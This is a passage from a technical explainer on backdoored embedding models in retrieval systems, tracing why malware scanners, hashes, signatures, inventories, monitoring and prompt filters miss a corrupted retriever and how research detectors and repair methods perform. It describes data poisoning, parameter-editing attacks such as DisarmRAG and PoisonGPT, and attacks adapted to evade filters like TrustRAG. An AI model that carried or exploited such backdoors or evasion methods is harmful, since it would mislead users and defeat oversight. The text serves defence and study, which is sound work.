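| Stage | Tool | What it inspects | Report on the corrupted model |
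|---|---|---|---|
| On the hub | Malware and pickle scanners | Known malware, and code that runs on loading | No threat found |
| Download | Safetensors loader | Whether the file has the declared layout | Loads normally |
| Download | Hash and signature check | Whether the files match what the publisher signed | Valid |
| Installation | Dependency scanner | Names and versions of software packages | Perhaps an outdated library; nothing about the model |
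| Installation | Bill of materials | The list of components | A complete entry for the model |
| Acceptance | Public benchmark | Average quality on public questions | Pass |
| In use | Endpoint and network monitoring | Programs, file changes and connections | Normal activity |
| In use | Data-loss prevention | Sensitive text leaving the firm | Nothing |
| In use | Prompt filter | Text going to the language model | A harmless question and a genuine contract |
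| In use | Vector store log | Who added, changed or deleted records | Routine additions by an authorised program |

All of these reports would be accurate.

### Malware and pickle scanners

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the publisher uploads a change, according to its documentation, *Malware Scanning*. One scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover attacks through pickle, a file format that can hold instructions for Python. A second scan therefore reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the outside functions they would import, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is "not 100% foolproof".

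Hugging Face also shows scan results from Protect AI and JFrog. Its *Third-party scanner* describes Protect AI's product as catching exploits in pickle and other formats. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which checks files with many antivirus engines, announced that its results would appear there too. Its announcement mentions data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks of shared models, but the specialised tools it was adding (picklescan, safepickle and ModelScan) look for files that behave unsafely when loaded.

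JFrog's scanner finds code in a model file and checks whether it is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the scanner can check this way, but not safetensors, the format of the attacker's model. The omission is reasonable because a safetensors file contains no code.

In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a ReversingLabs researcher criticises the scanner Picklescan for relying on a blacklist of dangerous functions, which may not cover new threats. Fickling, described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), permits only imports known to be safe, which is a stronger defence against hostile code. But a pickle file with corrupted parameters can import exactly the same functions as one with sound parameters, so it would pass either check.

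A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that all five used GGUF, a format for running models on local computers. Two of them contained a Windows remote-control program after the model's parameters, where the loading software never reads. In one, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

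Düzgün also built a tool that strips out such additions and leaves the parameters unchanged. This repairs a file with a program attached, but it wouldn't repair corrupted parameters. For the same reason, the count of five doesn't indicate how many of the 3.27 million repositories contain a backdoored model.

### What the safetensors format guarantees

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share parameters without the risk of running code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format on the company's site. A safetensors file has a header that describes each block of numbers, called a tensor, followed by the numbers themselves. As Düzgün points out, the loader rejects a file if the declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program as in the GGUF files.

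Suppose the header declares a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, each stored in four bytes. The table must then occupy

1,024 × 1,024 × 4 = 4,194,304 bytes

If an attacker changes some of the numbers, the table is still 4,194,304 bytes and the file still loads. The loader has no list of correct values to compare them with, and there could hardly be one, because every legitimate fine-tuning run produces different values.

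Some models in this format also come with separate Python files, which the loading library will run if the developer allows it. The firm's scanners are still useful for those files.

### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, converts a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Two files with matching hashes can therefore be treated as identical. If the hashes differ, so do the files, but comparing the hashes doesn't show how much the files differ or whether the difference matters.

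Hashes work well against the kind of tampering shown in PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration. Mithril Security, a French company developing a product to prove where models come from, edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. It then uploaded the edited model, which named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On a public benchmark, the model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. But anyone who compared its hash with that of EleutherAI's file would have found a mismatch, and a supposed copy of GPT-J-6B has no good reason to differ.

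The firm's model is presented as a fine-tuned version of BAAI's bge-m3. Its hash matches the one on the publisher's page, but that shows only that the download is intact. The model differs from the original bge-m3, as do hundreds of legitimate fine-tuned versions. To expose the backdoor, the engineer would need to compare the model with a clean version fine-tuned in the same way except for the attack, but the attacker has no reason to publish one.

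Hashes do help after the firm has chosen a version. In the larger of the two campaigns that Düzgün found, the attacker uploaded the models first and later changed the templates that prepare their prompts. A publisher could similarly replace a sound embedding model with a corrupted one after it had gained users. A firm that always fetches the latest version would then get the corrupted model, but pinning the exact version it tested would protect it until it upgraded.

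### What a signature adds

A signature ties the hashes to a named party. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, according to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It published a standard format that June. The signer computes a hash for every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list, M. The signer then uses a private key to produce a signature:

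M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}

s = Sign(private key, M)

Anyone with the matching public key can check that s belongs to M, then recompute the files' hashes and compare them with the list. If both checks pass, the files haven't changed since someone with the private key signed them.

An attacker who signs a corrupted model produces a valid signature. The signature check doesn't establish that the signer is honest, that the training data was clean or that the model retrieves the right contract. Hugging Face likewise says that signed uploads to its site guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

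The check therefore depends heavily on whose signature the firm expects. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) gives commands for one common signing method, in which the user has to tell the verification program the signer's expected identity. The attacker's model fails if the engineer enters BAAI's identity, but passes if the engineer copies the identity from the attacker's page.

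Signing is a better defence for some other parts of a memory stack. OpenSSF's list can include the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the parameters. If an intruder on the firm's server maps the supplier's name to a different word in the tokenizer, or changes the pooling method in a listed configuration file, the next verification fails. But many firms probably verify a model only once, when they download it. The signature also doesn't cover settings that the firm's own code overrides, or parameters that someone alters in memory after the check. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that compromised hardware could let attackers change a model's parameters.

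Some large publishers have adopted the standard. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signing protects customers from altered copies of NVIDIA's models, but it does little for a firm choosing among adapted models from developers it doesn't know.

### Vulnerability scanners and bills of materials

A dependency scanner checks the names and versions of an application's packages against databases of known problems. For example, once a database includes the hijacked LiteLLM versions, a scanner can find every application that uses them. In the firm's assistant, the scanner would check the libraries that load and run the embedding model. It might recommend updating one, but the update would leave the corrupted model in place.

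A database could list a harmful model too, but only after someone discovers it, and no one has yet discovered this one.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. The two usual formats, OWASP's CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX, added support for AI models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. An entry can give the model's name, publisher, hash and licence, the model it was adapted from, and its training data. For the corrupted model, it might list bge-m3 as the base and a public collection of purchasing contracts as the data. Both details could be true, but the publisher supplies them and could leave out the extra training examples that created the backdoor.

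*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub post by ralphbean, distinguishes three kinds of record: signatures help verify a model's integrity and authenticity, provenance records describe how it was built, and bills of materials list what went into it. A provenance record from an independent training service would be harder to falsify than the publisher's own description, and it might lead a reviewer to the suspicious examples. Someone would still have to examine the data.

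An inventory is most valuable after someone discovers a compromised model. If a researcher exposed the attacker's model next year, a firm with good records could identify within minutes every assistant that used it and when each one started. The firm could use those dates to decide which answers and memories to review. A firm without an inventory would have to search its servers for copies, perhaps under different file names.

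### The acceptance test

Before installing the model, the engineer runs a public benchmark, and the model does well because none of the questions mentions the supplier. The engineer correctly concludes that the model searches well in general, as the attacker intended.

A test the firm wrote from its own contracts would be more likely to include the supplier, especially if the questions came from real use. But the engineer has no particular reason to test this supplier more than any other.

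### Monitoring the running system

Endpoint monitoring records which programs run on a computer, which files they change and which other computers they contact. It could catch the reverse shell in the nullifAI models or the program the MemOS attackers launched, because both did something an embedding model has no reason to do. The firm's corrupted model reads text, performs the same sequence of multiplications as the original bge-m3 and returns 1,024 numbers, with only the values differing.

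Network monitoring provides even less evidence of the compromise. A corrupted embedding is the same size as a correct one (4,096 bytes, at four bytes per number) and takes the same route from the model to the vector store. The attacker's computer never appears in the traffic.

Data-loss prevention software checks outgoing emails, uploads and messages for material such as card numbers or confidential documents. In the example, the wrong supplier contract goes to an employee who is allowed to read all of them, so no data leaves the firm. If the assistant served customers instead, and a corrupted search returned another customer's contract, the software might well block the answer. The firm would then know about a leak, but its engineers would probably look first for a mistake in the access permissions.

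Prompt filters check what users send to a language model, and sometimes the retrieved text as well, for hidden instructions or harmful content. An attack like DisarmRAG adds an instruction to the retrieved text, which a filter could detect, although Dai and colleagues report that theirs evaded the anomaly detection they tested. Xu and colleagues' attacks on an unaltered collection add no text for a filter to detect. In the firm's case, the filter receives a routine question about payment terms and a genuine contract that contains them. To flag the error, it would have to determine that this was the wrong contract, which would mean doing the retriever's job.

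If an intruder tampers with the stored records, for example by swapping the links for two documents or planting a new one, a good vector store log shows which account made the change and when. But the firm's normal loading program adds the corrupted model's embeddings, so the log shows an authorised account adding records. The backdoor may also leave the stored records unaffected. In the earlier example with the supplier's name, the documents kept their correct positions and only the question's position changed. A search writes nothing to the store, so a log of writes would have no entry for it.

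### When another company runs the model

With a hosted embedding service, the firm has no model file to scan, hash or check for a signature. The encrypted connection shows that the embeddings came from the provider's server and that nobody altered them on the way. The provider may supply an independent auditor's report on its security, which typically covers things like who can change its systems. Neither establishes which parameters produced an embedding, and the model name the service returns doesn't either, because it is a label the provider chooses.

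The customer can check the service a little more closely when it runs an open model. For example, the customer could embed some texts with its own copy of BAAI's bge-m3 and compare the results with those from a hosted version. Small differences are normal, because providers use different hardware and may store parameters with fewer digits. A large difference would be a reason to question the provider. The customer can't do this with a proprietary model, which has no public copy.

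Despite this, a small firm is probably safer with an established provider than with a model from an unknown account. To corrupt the hosted model, an attacker would have to break into the provider, recruit one of its employees or persuade it to adopt a bad model. However, one successful attack could affect every customer, and they would all depend on the provider to discover it.

### Is a list of trusted publishers enough?

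A security manager could reasonably say that the firm's mistake was installing a model from an unknown account. If the firm had accepted only signed models from a few established publishers and pinned the versions, the attacker's model would never have reached the acceptance test. This is good advice, and it is easy to follow where a general-purpose model works well enough.

A strict list of approved publishers is a bigger drawback where specialised models are much better. EchoesML's version of bge-m3, for example, was far better than the original on Georgian queries, and a firm with a strict list would have to give up that gain or train its own version. Training its own would remove the need to trust an unknown publisher, but the firm would still have to trust the training data, which Long and colleagues showed can also carry a backdoor. An approved publisher can also lose control of its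 signing key or unknowingly train on contaminated data.

The policy is essentially a judgement about people. No tool in the table can confirm that judgement by reading the model, because ordinary security products cannot inspect a model's weights for tampering. Google (2025), explaining the need for signatures, called models "an uninspectable collection of weights", which is somewhat too strong, since researchers do examine parameters for signs of tampering.

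### What official guidance recommends

The US standards institute NIST (2025) reached much the same view in its guide to attacks on machine learning, advising that scanning model files for vulnerabilities can help with some supply-chain risks but that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches. Security companies have started to offer such methods. For example, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a separate detection method for LoRA models, which adapt an existing model by adding a small set of parameters.

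NIST's newer and more detailed advice is mostly unfinished. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the guide on 9 November 2026, focused on attacks on agents, and is accepting comments until 18 December. It is also preparing five lists of security controls for AI systems, which will cover model parameters and configuration settings. None of the five is specifically about retrieval. The latest text on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is a January 2026 outline for systems that make predictions. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence".

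The March 2025 guide also advises treating a model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its outputs can do, which a firm can start doing now. The firm's accounts department, for example, could look up each contract by number in the contract register before paying a large invoice. A clerk would then find the right payment terms even if the assistant had retrieved the wrong contract.

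## Can a corrupted model be found or repaired by examining it?

Looking up a contract by number can stop one wrong payment, but it leaves the backdoor in the model. To remove the backdoor, the firm would have to establish that the model is corrupt and then repair or replace it. Researchers have tried four main ways of finding a backdoor: searching for the trigger, looking for unusual groups among the embeddings, changing queries slightly and comparing the results, and computing statistics of the parameters.

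Most of these methods began as tests for classifiers. A retriever has no labels, so Xu and colleagues had to adapt the methods before trying them on their corrupted retrievers. A poor result may therefore reflect the adaptation rather than the original method.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. For each label, it computes the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to any image. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, that change probably resembles the trigger. PICCOLO, from 2022, applies a similar search to text classifiers.

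For retrievers, Xu and colleagues replaced the labels with a reference model, a trusted model to compare with the suspect one. They look for a vector u, which takes the place of an extra word in the query. It should move the suspect model's embeddings a long way and the reference model's only a little. The movement of a query x is

D(x, u) = 1 − cos(embedding of x, embedding of x with u added)

and the search tries to make the following quantity large, averaged over many queries:

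D_suspect(x, u) − 0.5 × D_reference(x, u)

A small penalty keeps u about as long as the vectors of real words.

In the earlier example, adding the supplier's name moved the hotel question from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.866). The cosine between those positions is 0.5, so D is 0.5. If the name moves the reference model's embedding by only 0.02, it scores 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. A harmless word that moves both models' embeddings by 0.02 scores only 0.01, so the search would settle on something close to the name.

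Searching over real words is harder, because the search can't change one word gradually into another. With a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, a trigger three pieces long has 27 trillion possible forms. Xu and colleagues' artificial vector avoids this problem, but it may not correspond to any actual word.

The method also relies on the trigger affecting many different queries. Dai and colleagues argue that it would almost certainly fail on their edited retriever, which misbehaves only for a few chosen questions. They didn't test this, but their reasoning is plausible because no added word activates their attack.

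### Looking for unusual groups

A backdoor may pull all questions containing its trigger word into one part of the embedding space, even if they are on unrelated subjects. Activation clustering is used to find this group by embedding a batch of questions, sorting them into two clusters and flagging the smaller one as suspicious.

Spectral signatures, another method, looks for a shared direction instead. It subtracts the batch's average embedding, ē, from each question's embedding, e, and finds the direction v along which the batch varies most. Each question then receives the score

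((e − ē) · v)²

so questions far out along that direction look most suspicious.

Both methods need only embeddings, so the engineer doesn't have to supply the parameters, a reference model or a list of triggered questions. But the batch has to contain some triggered questions. Xu and colleagues fitted these detectors to random batches of 128 questions, which contained about four triggered ones on average. If 0.5% of the questions at the firm mention the supplier, a random batch of 128 has a 53% chance of containing none of them. An engineer who checks a new model with public questions may have no triggered questions in any batch.

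### Changing the question slightly

A backdoored retriever may also respond oddly to small changes in a question. The test for top-k instability adds a neutral word to the question and compares the new results with the old ones, using the distance

1 − (passages in both lists) / (different passages in the two lists together)

If two of three passages stay the same, the two lists contain four different passages in total and share two of them, so the distance is 0.5. Xu and colleagues averaged this distance over eight added words. They adapted a method called RAP similarly, but measured how far the embedding moves instead of how the results change.

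STRIP makes larger changes. In the retrieval version, it joins the first half of a question to the second half of eight others and collects the results. It then computes their entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is each document's share of the results. Eight mixed questions with three results each produce 24 results. If the same three documents appear every time, H is log 3, or about 1.1. If all 24 differ, H is log 24, or about 3.2. A backdoor that keeps forcing the same document into the results should lower H. But the trigger disappears from every mixture if it was in the second half of the question, which may partly explain STRIP's weak results.

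*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to images. The program covers more and more of an image and tracks its embedding. An ordinary image's embedding shifts gradually, while that of an image with a trigger hardly moves at first, then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. The method needs only the image and the suspect model. The experiments used models that process images, so they don't show whether deleting words from a question would produce a similar jump.

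### Seven detectors on corrupted retrievers

Xu and colleagues tried seven detectors on 1,000 unaltered questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer. Thirty of the questions happened to contain the trigger word. The detectors gave every question a suspicion score without any information about which ones contained it.

The usual summary of such scores is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered question scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector gets 100% if it ranks every triggered question above every ordinary one, 50% if it guesses, and 0% if it ranks every triggered question below every ordinary one.

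The researchers report the distance from 50, averaged over repeated runs, so the best possible result is 50. They tested one backdoor that promotes barely relevant passages and another that always returns the article on Pavia Cathedral:

| Detector | What it needs besides questions | Irrelevant passages | Cathedral article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Embeddings | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Top-k instability | Search results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
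| Activation clustering | Embeddings | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO, adapted | Parameters and a reference model | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse, adapted | Parameters and a reference model | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| STRIP, adapted | Search results | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| RAP, adapted | Embeddings | 11.4 | 6.3 |

The highest figures look excellent, since a distance of 46.5 corresponds to an AUROC of up to 96.5%, but the lowest are close to chance. With so few triggered questions, a detector that guessed at random would average a distance of about 4 to 5, so RAP's 6.3 is very weak evidence that it works. The adapted RAP also leaves out the specially trained disturbance that the original method uses. PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse run the same code here, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

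Measuring an AUROC's distance from 50% hides whether a detector scored triggered questions higher or lower than ordinary ones. For the cathedral backdoor, the AUROC for top-k instability was 16%, which is as far from 50% as 84% is. Triggered questions gave unusually stable results, presumably because the cathedral article came back whichever word the test added. An engineer who flagged the questions with the least stable results would have flagged mostly ordinary ones.

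Activation clustering was less consistent. Its AUROC for the cathedral backdoor averaged 68.1%, and its distance from 50% averaged 35.3 points. If every run had fallen on the same side of 50%, the average AUROC would have been 85.3% or 14.7%. About a quarter of the total distance must therefore have come from runs below 50%, in which the triggered questions looked less suspicious than the others. Without labels, an engineer couldn't tell which runs those were.

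The small number of triggered questions makes all the figures imprecise. For the detectors that learned from 128 questions, about 26 triggered ones were left to score in each run. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change that run's AUROC by almost 4 points. Repeating the test 200 times averages out the random choice of batches, but every repeat uses the same 30 triggered questions.

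More seriously, Xu and colleagues report no results for the same detectors on an uncorrupted retriever. Questions that share a word often share a subject or a form, so an uncorrupted one might also place some of them close together. Part of the separation could therefore be unrelated to the backdoor.

Even with a high AUROC, many of the questions flagged for the engineer would be false positives. Suppose the scores of triggered and ordinary questions follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 96.5%, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary questions would catch about 82% of triggered ones. Among the 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it would flag about 25 triggered and 49 ordinary questions. If only 0.5% of questions contained the trigger, as at the firm, about one in 13 flagged questions would contain it. The engineer would then have to work out what the correctly flagged questions had in common.

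Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares for such detectors can lower most of these scores considerably while keeping the backdoor.

### Looking for planted code

The spectral signatures method performed best in that test but found nothing when Li and colleagues used it against their attack on programming assistants. Xu and colleagues had applied it to questions, whose embeddings their backdoor moves, while Li and colleagues applied it to the code collection to look for the insecure snippets they had planted. A snippet can have an ordinary embedding and still rank first for a question that the backdoor has affected.

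These are the shares of planted snippets that each detector flagged for the three common words used as triggers:

| Detector | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KillBadCode | 65% | 70% | 55% |

KillBadCode looks for names and symbols that are improbable in normal code and removes every snippet that contains one. When Li and colleagues tested it, it removed more than half of the insecure snippets, but only because they also contained harmless names that it wrongly flagged. None of the flagged names was the hidden mark the researchers had planted, and the tool flagged exactly the same names in a collection with no planted code.

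The same doubt applies to activation clustering, which always labels one whole cluster as suspicious. If that cluster contained half of a 22,000-snippet collection, it would include about half of the planted snippets by chance. A detector's recall, the share of planted snippets it finds, is hard to interpret without the number of clean snippets it also flags.

Clearing out every planted snippet would protect users from this particular attack, at least until someone planted more. The retriever would still be corrupt.

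### Statistics of the parameters

The parameters of a neural network form large tables of numbers, or matrices. Mathematicians can break any matrix W into simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the size of each component. Earlier research on large language models found that planting a backdoor can concentrate a matrix's energy (usually the sum of its squared singular values) in a few components.

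Dai and colleagues looked for this sign in the retriever Contriever after their DisarmRAG edit. They compared the edited model with the original Contriever and with a legitimate version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, assuming the defender already knew which layers to inspect. In all three models, the four largest components held an average of 9% of the energy, and the 32 largest held 20%. The edited model's singular values differed from the original's by 0.0000080 on one measure, and from the fine-tuned version's by 0.0000081.

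Those figures don't help a defender detect the edit, but that may be due more to a coarse test than to a subtle edit. The measure barely distinguished the fine-tuned version from the original, even though the fine-tuned version had been through an extra round of training. It would probably miss many other kinds of change, harmful or not.

Subtracting the original model's parameters from the suspect model's should be more sensitive. DisarmRAG builds its changes from a small number of components, so the difference between the edited and original matrices should contain only those components. But the defender needs the exact model from before the edit, and for a specialised version of bge-m3, the publisher may be the only one who has it. Some honest developers also adapt models with LoRA, which produces differences that are also built from a few components, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove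 tampering.

### Detectors that judge a whole model

A firm choosing a model needs to know whether the model itself is corrupted, rather than which questions are suspicious. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, which tests for corruption by examining the part of a vision-language model that turns captions into embeddings. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known such model, places captions and images in one space so that each caption lies near its image.

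These models compute a vector for each word of a caption. Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger makes these vectors nearly alike, with an average similarity of about 0.8, because the network computes them all mostly from the trigger. AMDET searches for an artificial word vector that has this effect and also shifts the whole caption's embedding in the suspect model but not in a reference model. The search uses about 4,000 short texts and takes five to six minutes on one high-end gaming graphics card.

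The search also found such a vector in OpenAI's official CLIP, which has no known planted backdoor. Wang and colleagues call this a natural backdoor feature. They found that the model's behaviour changes smoothly around a planted backdoor and irregularly around a natural one, so AMDET also tests for smoothness before raising an alarm.

The researchers tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 that they had fine-tuned normally. On average, 91.9% of the models it flagged were backdoored (precision), and it flagged 88.9% of the backdoored models (recall). Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 89.9%. The F1 for answers is a different score that measures overlapping words.

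AMDET's accuracy differs widely between model families. If the researchers divided the normal models equally among their six tests, the published percentages imply false alarms on about 13% of the normal models based on CLIP and LongCLIP, and on none of those based on SigLIP. The rate over all 1,800 normal models is 8.7%. However, AMDET missed more of the backdoors in SigLIP models, finding about 79% of them. When the researchers trained CLIP backdoors specifically to suppress the sign AMDET looks for, it still found at least 96% of them.

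*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoor triggers in general-purpose base models such as BERT. In a backdoored BERT, two different texts that both contained the trigger had a similarity of 0.99. A text with the trigger and the same text without it had a similarity of only 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a sound model. Patronus tries many words, keeps those that move the output most towards this pattern, and accepts a word as a trigger if the similarities pass two thresholds. It needs the model's parameters and a small set of clean texts, but no reference model.

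Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. The published figure of "at least 98.3%" is the average for the model family that includes the single miss. Because all 436 models had backdoors, this test can't measure how often Patronus would wrongly flag a clean one.

Neither team tested a model that searches documents in its main experiments. AMDET's results are more relevant because CLIP's caption model, like bge-m3, is an embedding model trained on matching pairs. But both detectors assume a fixed trigger that has much the same effect on any text. The cathedral backdoor fits that assumption fairly well, a backdoor that responds to grammar mistakes fits it less well, and one that responds to a single question doesn't fit it at all.

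### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the models in AMDET's test had backdoors. The share among real downloads is surely far smaller, so an alarm there is more likely to be false.

Suppose one embedding model in 10,000 is corrupt, and a detector catches 90% of corrupt models and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones. If someone screens 10,000 models, the detector will on average raise

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 correct alarms, and
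- 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms.

About 0.2% of alarms are correct (0.9 / 500.9). With AMDET's average detection rate of 88.9% and false-alarm rate of 8.7%, the share would be about 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one sound model in 11,000. Researchers would need to test tens of thousands of sound models to establish a rate that low.

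Running several detectors helps if their errors are unrelated. Each alarm from a detector like this one then multiplies the odds of corruption by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The probability of corruption is about 0.2% after one alarm, 3% after two, and 37% after three. In practice, the errors are probably related. A sound model with a natural backdoor feature could set off every detector that searches for triggers, so the second and third alarms would add much less evidence.

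False alarms are most troublesome for whoever screens models in bulk. A hub that applied the detector to two million models would get about 100,000 of them, and nobody has a quick way to check each one. A firm choosing among several similar models can reject any that sets off an alarm and try the next, so a 5% chance of rejecting a sound model matters little. The firm may also have reason to put the chance that a model is corrupted above one in 10,000, for example if the publisher's account is new and the model suits the firm's business suspiciously well.

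If the detector raises no alarm, the probability that the model is corrupted falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 95,000. That holds only if the detector catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers would use, and none of the tests on document retrievers described here shows that it does.

### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

A firm that suspects its model is corrupted could try to train the backdoor away without first confirming that it exists. Xu and colleagues tested two common methods on one of their corrupted retrievers, giving the defender 27,500 correct pairs of questions and passages. The first method trains the model further on these pairs. The second, called pruning, sets the smallest 30% of the weights in certain layers to zero before the same training. This is meant to remove a backdoor that depends on weights that ordinary searches hardly use.

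The table gives F1 for the answers:

| Question set and treatment | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no treatment | 53.99 | 25.62 | 28.37 |
| HotpotQA, further training | 55.51 | 25.46 | 30.05 |
| HotpotQA, pruning and training | 54.16 | 25.52 | 28.64 |
| TriviaQA, no treatment | 72.35 | 46.71 | 25.64 |
| TriviaQA, further training | 70.62 | 47.50 | 23.12 |
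| TriviaQA, pruning and training | 71.74 | 47.64 | 24.10 |

Neither treatment worked. On HotpotQA, further training restored performance on ordinary questions to the level of the uncorrupted retriever but left the backdoor intact, so the gap between ordinary and triggered questions grew. These are also the most favourable results, because the researchers tried several lengths of training for each treatment, up to 30 passes through the data, and reported the one with the best score on triggered questions.

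Further training on correct pairs probably changes a corrupted model little, because the model already handles ordinary questions well and its loss on those pairs is low. Unless the pairs include enough questions that name the supplier, training tends not to move such questions back to their proper positions in the embedding space.

Xu and colleagues also adapted BPO, a 2026 method designed for image models. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to forget it, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too. In one version, the defender's backdoor worked on every training example the researchers checked, and after its removal it worked on none of them. The attacker's backdoor survived, and F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 28.07 before the treatment and 25.99 afterwards. The researchers note that a better adaptation to retrieval might do more.

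Repair is much easier once the defender has found the trigger. Zhao and colleagues insert each trigger that Patronus finds into ordinary training texts, keep the correct labels, and train the model on the texts with and without the trigger. In one of their attacks on BERT, the trigger changed the model's classification of 100% of the film reviews tested. After the repair it changed 7.7%, about the same as the 8.0% for a model that never had a backdoor. The repair can work even when Patronus misses some triggers, apparently because several triggers lead to the same part of the model's output space.

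The same approach might work on a retriever, with correct passages in place of correct labels. The firm could add the supplier's name to ordinary questions and train the model to return the right contracts, but it would first have to suspect that the name was the trigger.

Repairing a corrupted model also saves less work than it seems to. Xu and colleagues embedded the whole collection again after each treatment, and a firm would have to do the same. A firm with thousands of reliable question-and-passage pairs could instead use them to fine-tune BAAI's original bge-m3.

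## Can the compromise be found by watching what is retrieved?

A firm that can't tell from a model's parameters whether someone has tampered with it can still check what the model retrieves. Each search takes a question and returns a list of texts, and a backdoor can only do harm by changing some of those lists. Many published checks look for text that an attacker planted. They don't help when every stored text is genuine and the retriever returns the wrong one, as with the firm's supplier contracts.

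### Filters on the retrieved text

The most direct check discards strange-looking texts before the language model receives them. Dai and colleagues tried several such filters on DisarmRAG's planted instruction. With no filter, the attack succeeded on 94% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions.

One filter removes text with a high perplexity, a sign of garbled wording. DisarmRAG's instruction scored 36, compared with 35 for normal text, so it passed every time and the attack's success rate stayed at 94%. The same filter cut GASLITE's success rate from 83% to 35%, because GASLITE's tuned wording scored 2,818.

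A second filter combines perplexity with a related score for fluency and with lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. For each measure, it calculates how unusual a text is:

z = (value − median) / (median distance from the median)

It then computes √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) for each text and discards any text whose score exceeds a threshold. A few extreme texts hardly affect a median, so they can't stretch the scale enough to look normal. DisarmRAG still succeeded 89% of the time because its instruction is ordinary prose.

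Other defences change the search itself. In one test, GPT-4o mini reworded each question in five ways before the retriever received it. The attack still succeeded 81% to 85% of the time on three question sets, and the retriever returned the planted instruction for at least about 99% of the reworded questions. The edited model evidently responds to a small range of similar questions.

Dai and colleagues also combined vector search with keyword search:

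score = 0.3 × keyword score + 0.7 × vector score

The weights help explain why the attack succeeded 90% of the time. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an instruction with a perfect vector score and no matching keywords gets 0.70. A genuine document with a perfect keyword score needs a vector score above 0.57 to rank above it. With k = 5, five documents would have to outscore the instruction to push it out of the results.

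TrustRAG did much better at first. It clusters the retrieved texts, filters out suspicious ones and consolidates the rest before the language model answers. DisarmRAG's success rate fell to 21.8%, close to the 18.0% for PoisonedRAG, which doesn't alter the retriever. After Dai and colleagues adapted their instruction to TrustRAG, the average success rate over three question sets rose to 71.7%. Because TrustRAG is public, other attackers could also adapt to it, so a firm shouldn't count on the 21.8%. The test doesn't show how well TrustRAG would do if its developers responded to the adapted attack.

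These filters would not detect Xu and colleagues' attacks, because those attacks return genuine documents from an unaltered collection. A simpler check might catch some attacks of that kind. If a question names a supplier, the software can check that the returned texts name the same supplier. This would catch a contract with another company, but not an expired contract with the right one.

### Comparison with a reference model

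To find genuine but wrong results, the firm can embed its collection with a second model it trusts, run the same questions through both models, and compare the results each one retrieves. It can't usefully compare the embeddings directly, because the two models may orient their embedding spaces differently.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) measures the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 minus the distance used in the test for top-k instability. Two top-five lists that share three chunks score 3/7, or 0.43. This measure ignores order, so *Beyond Benchmarks* also compares the ranks of the shared chunks.

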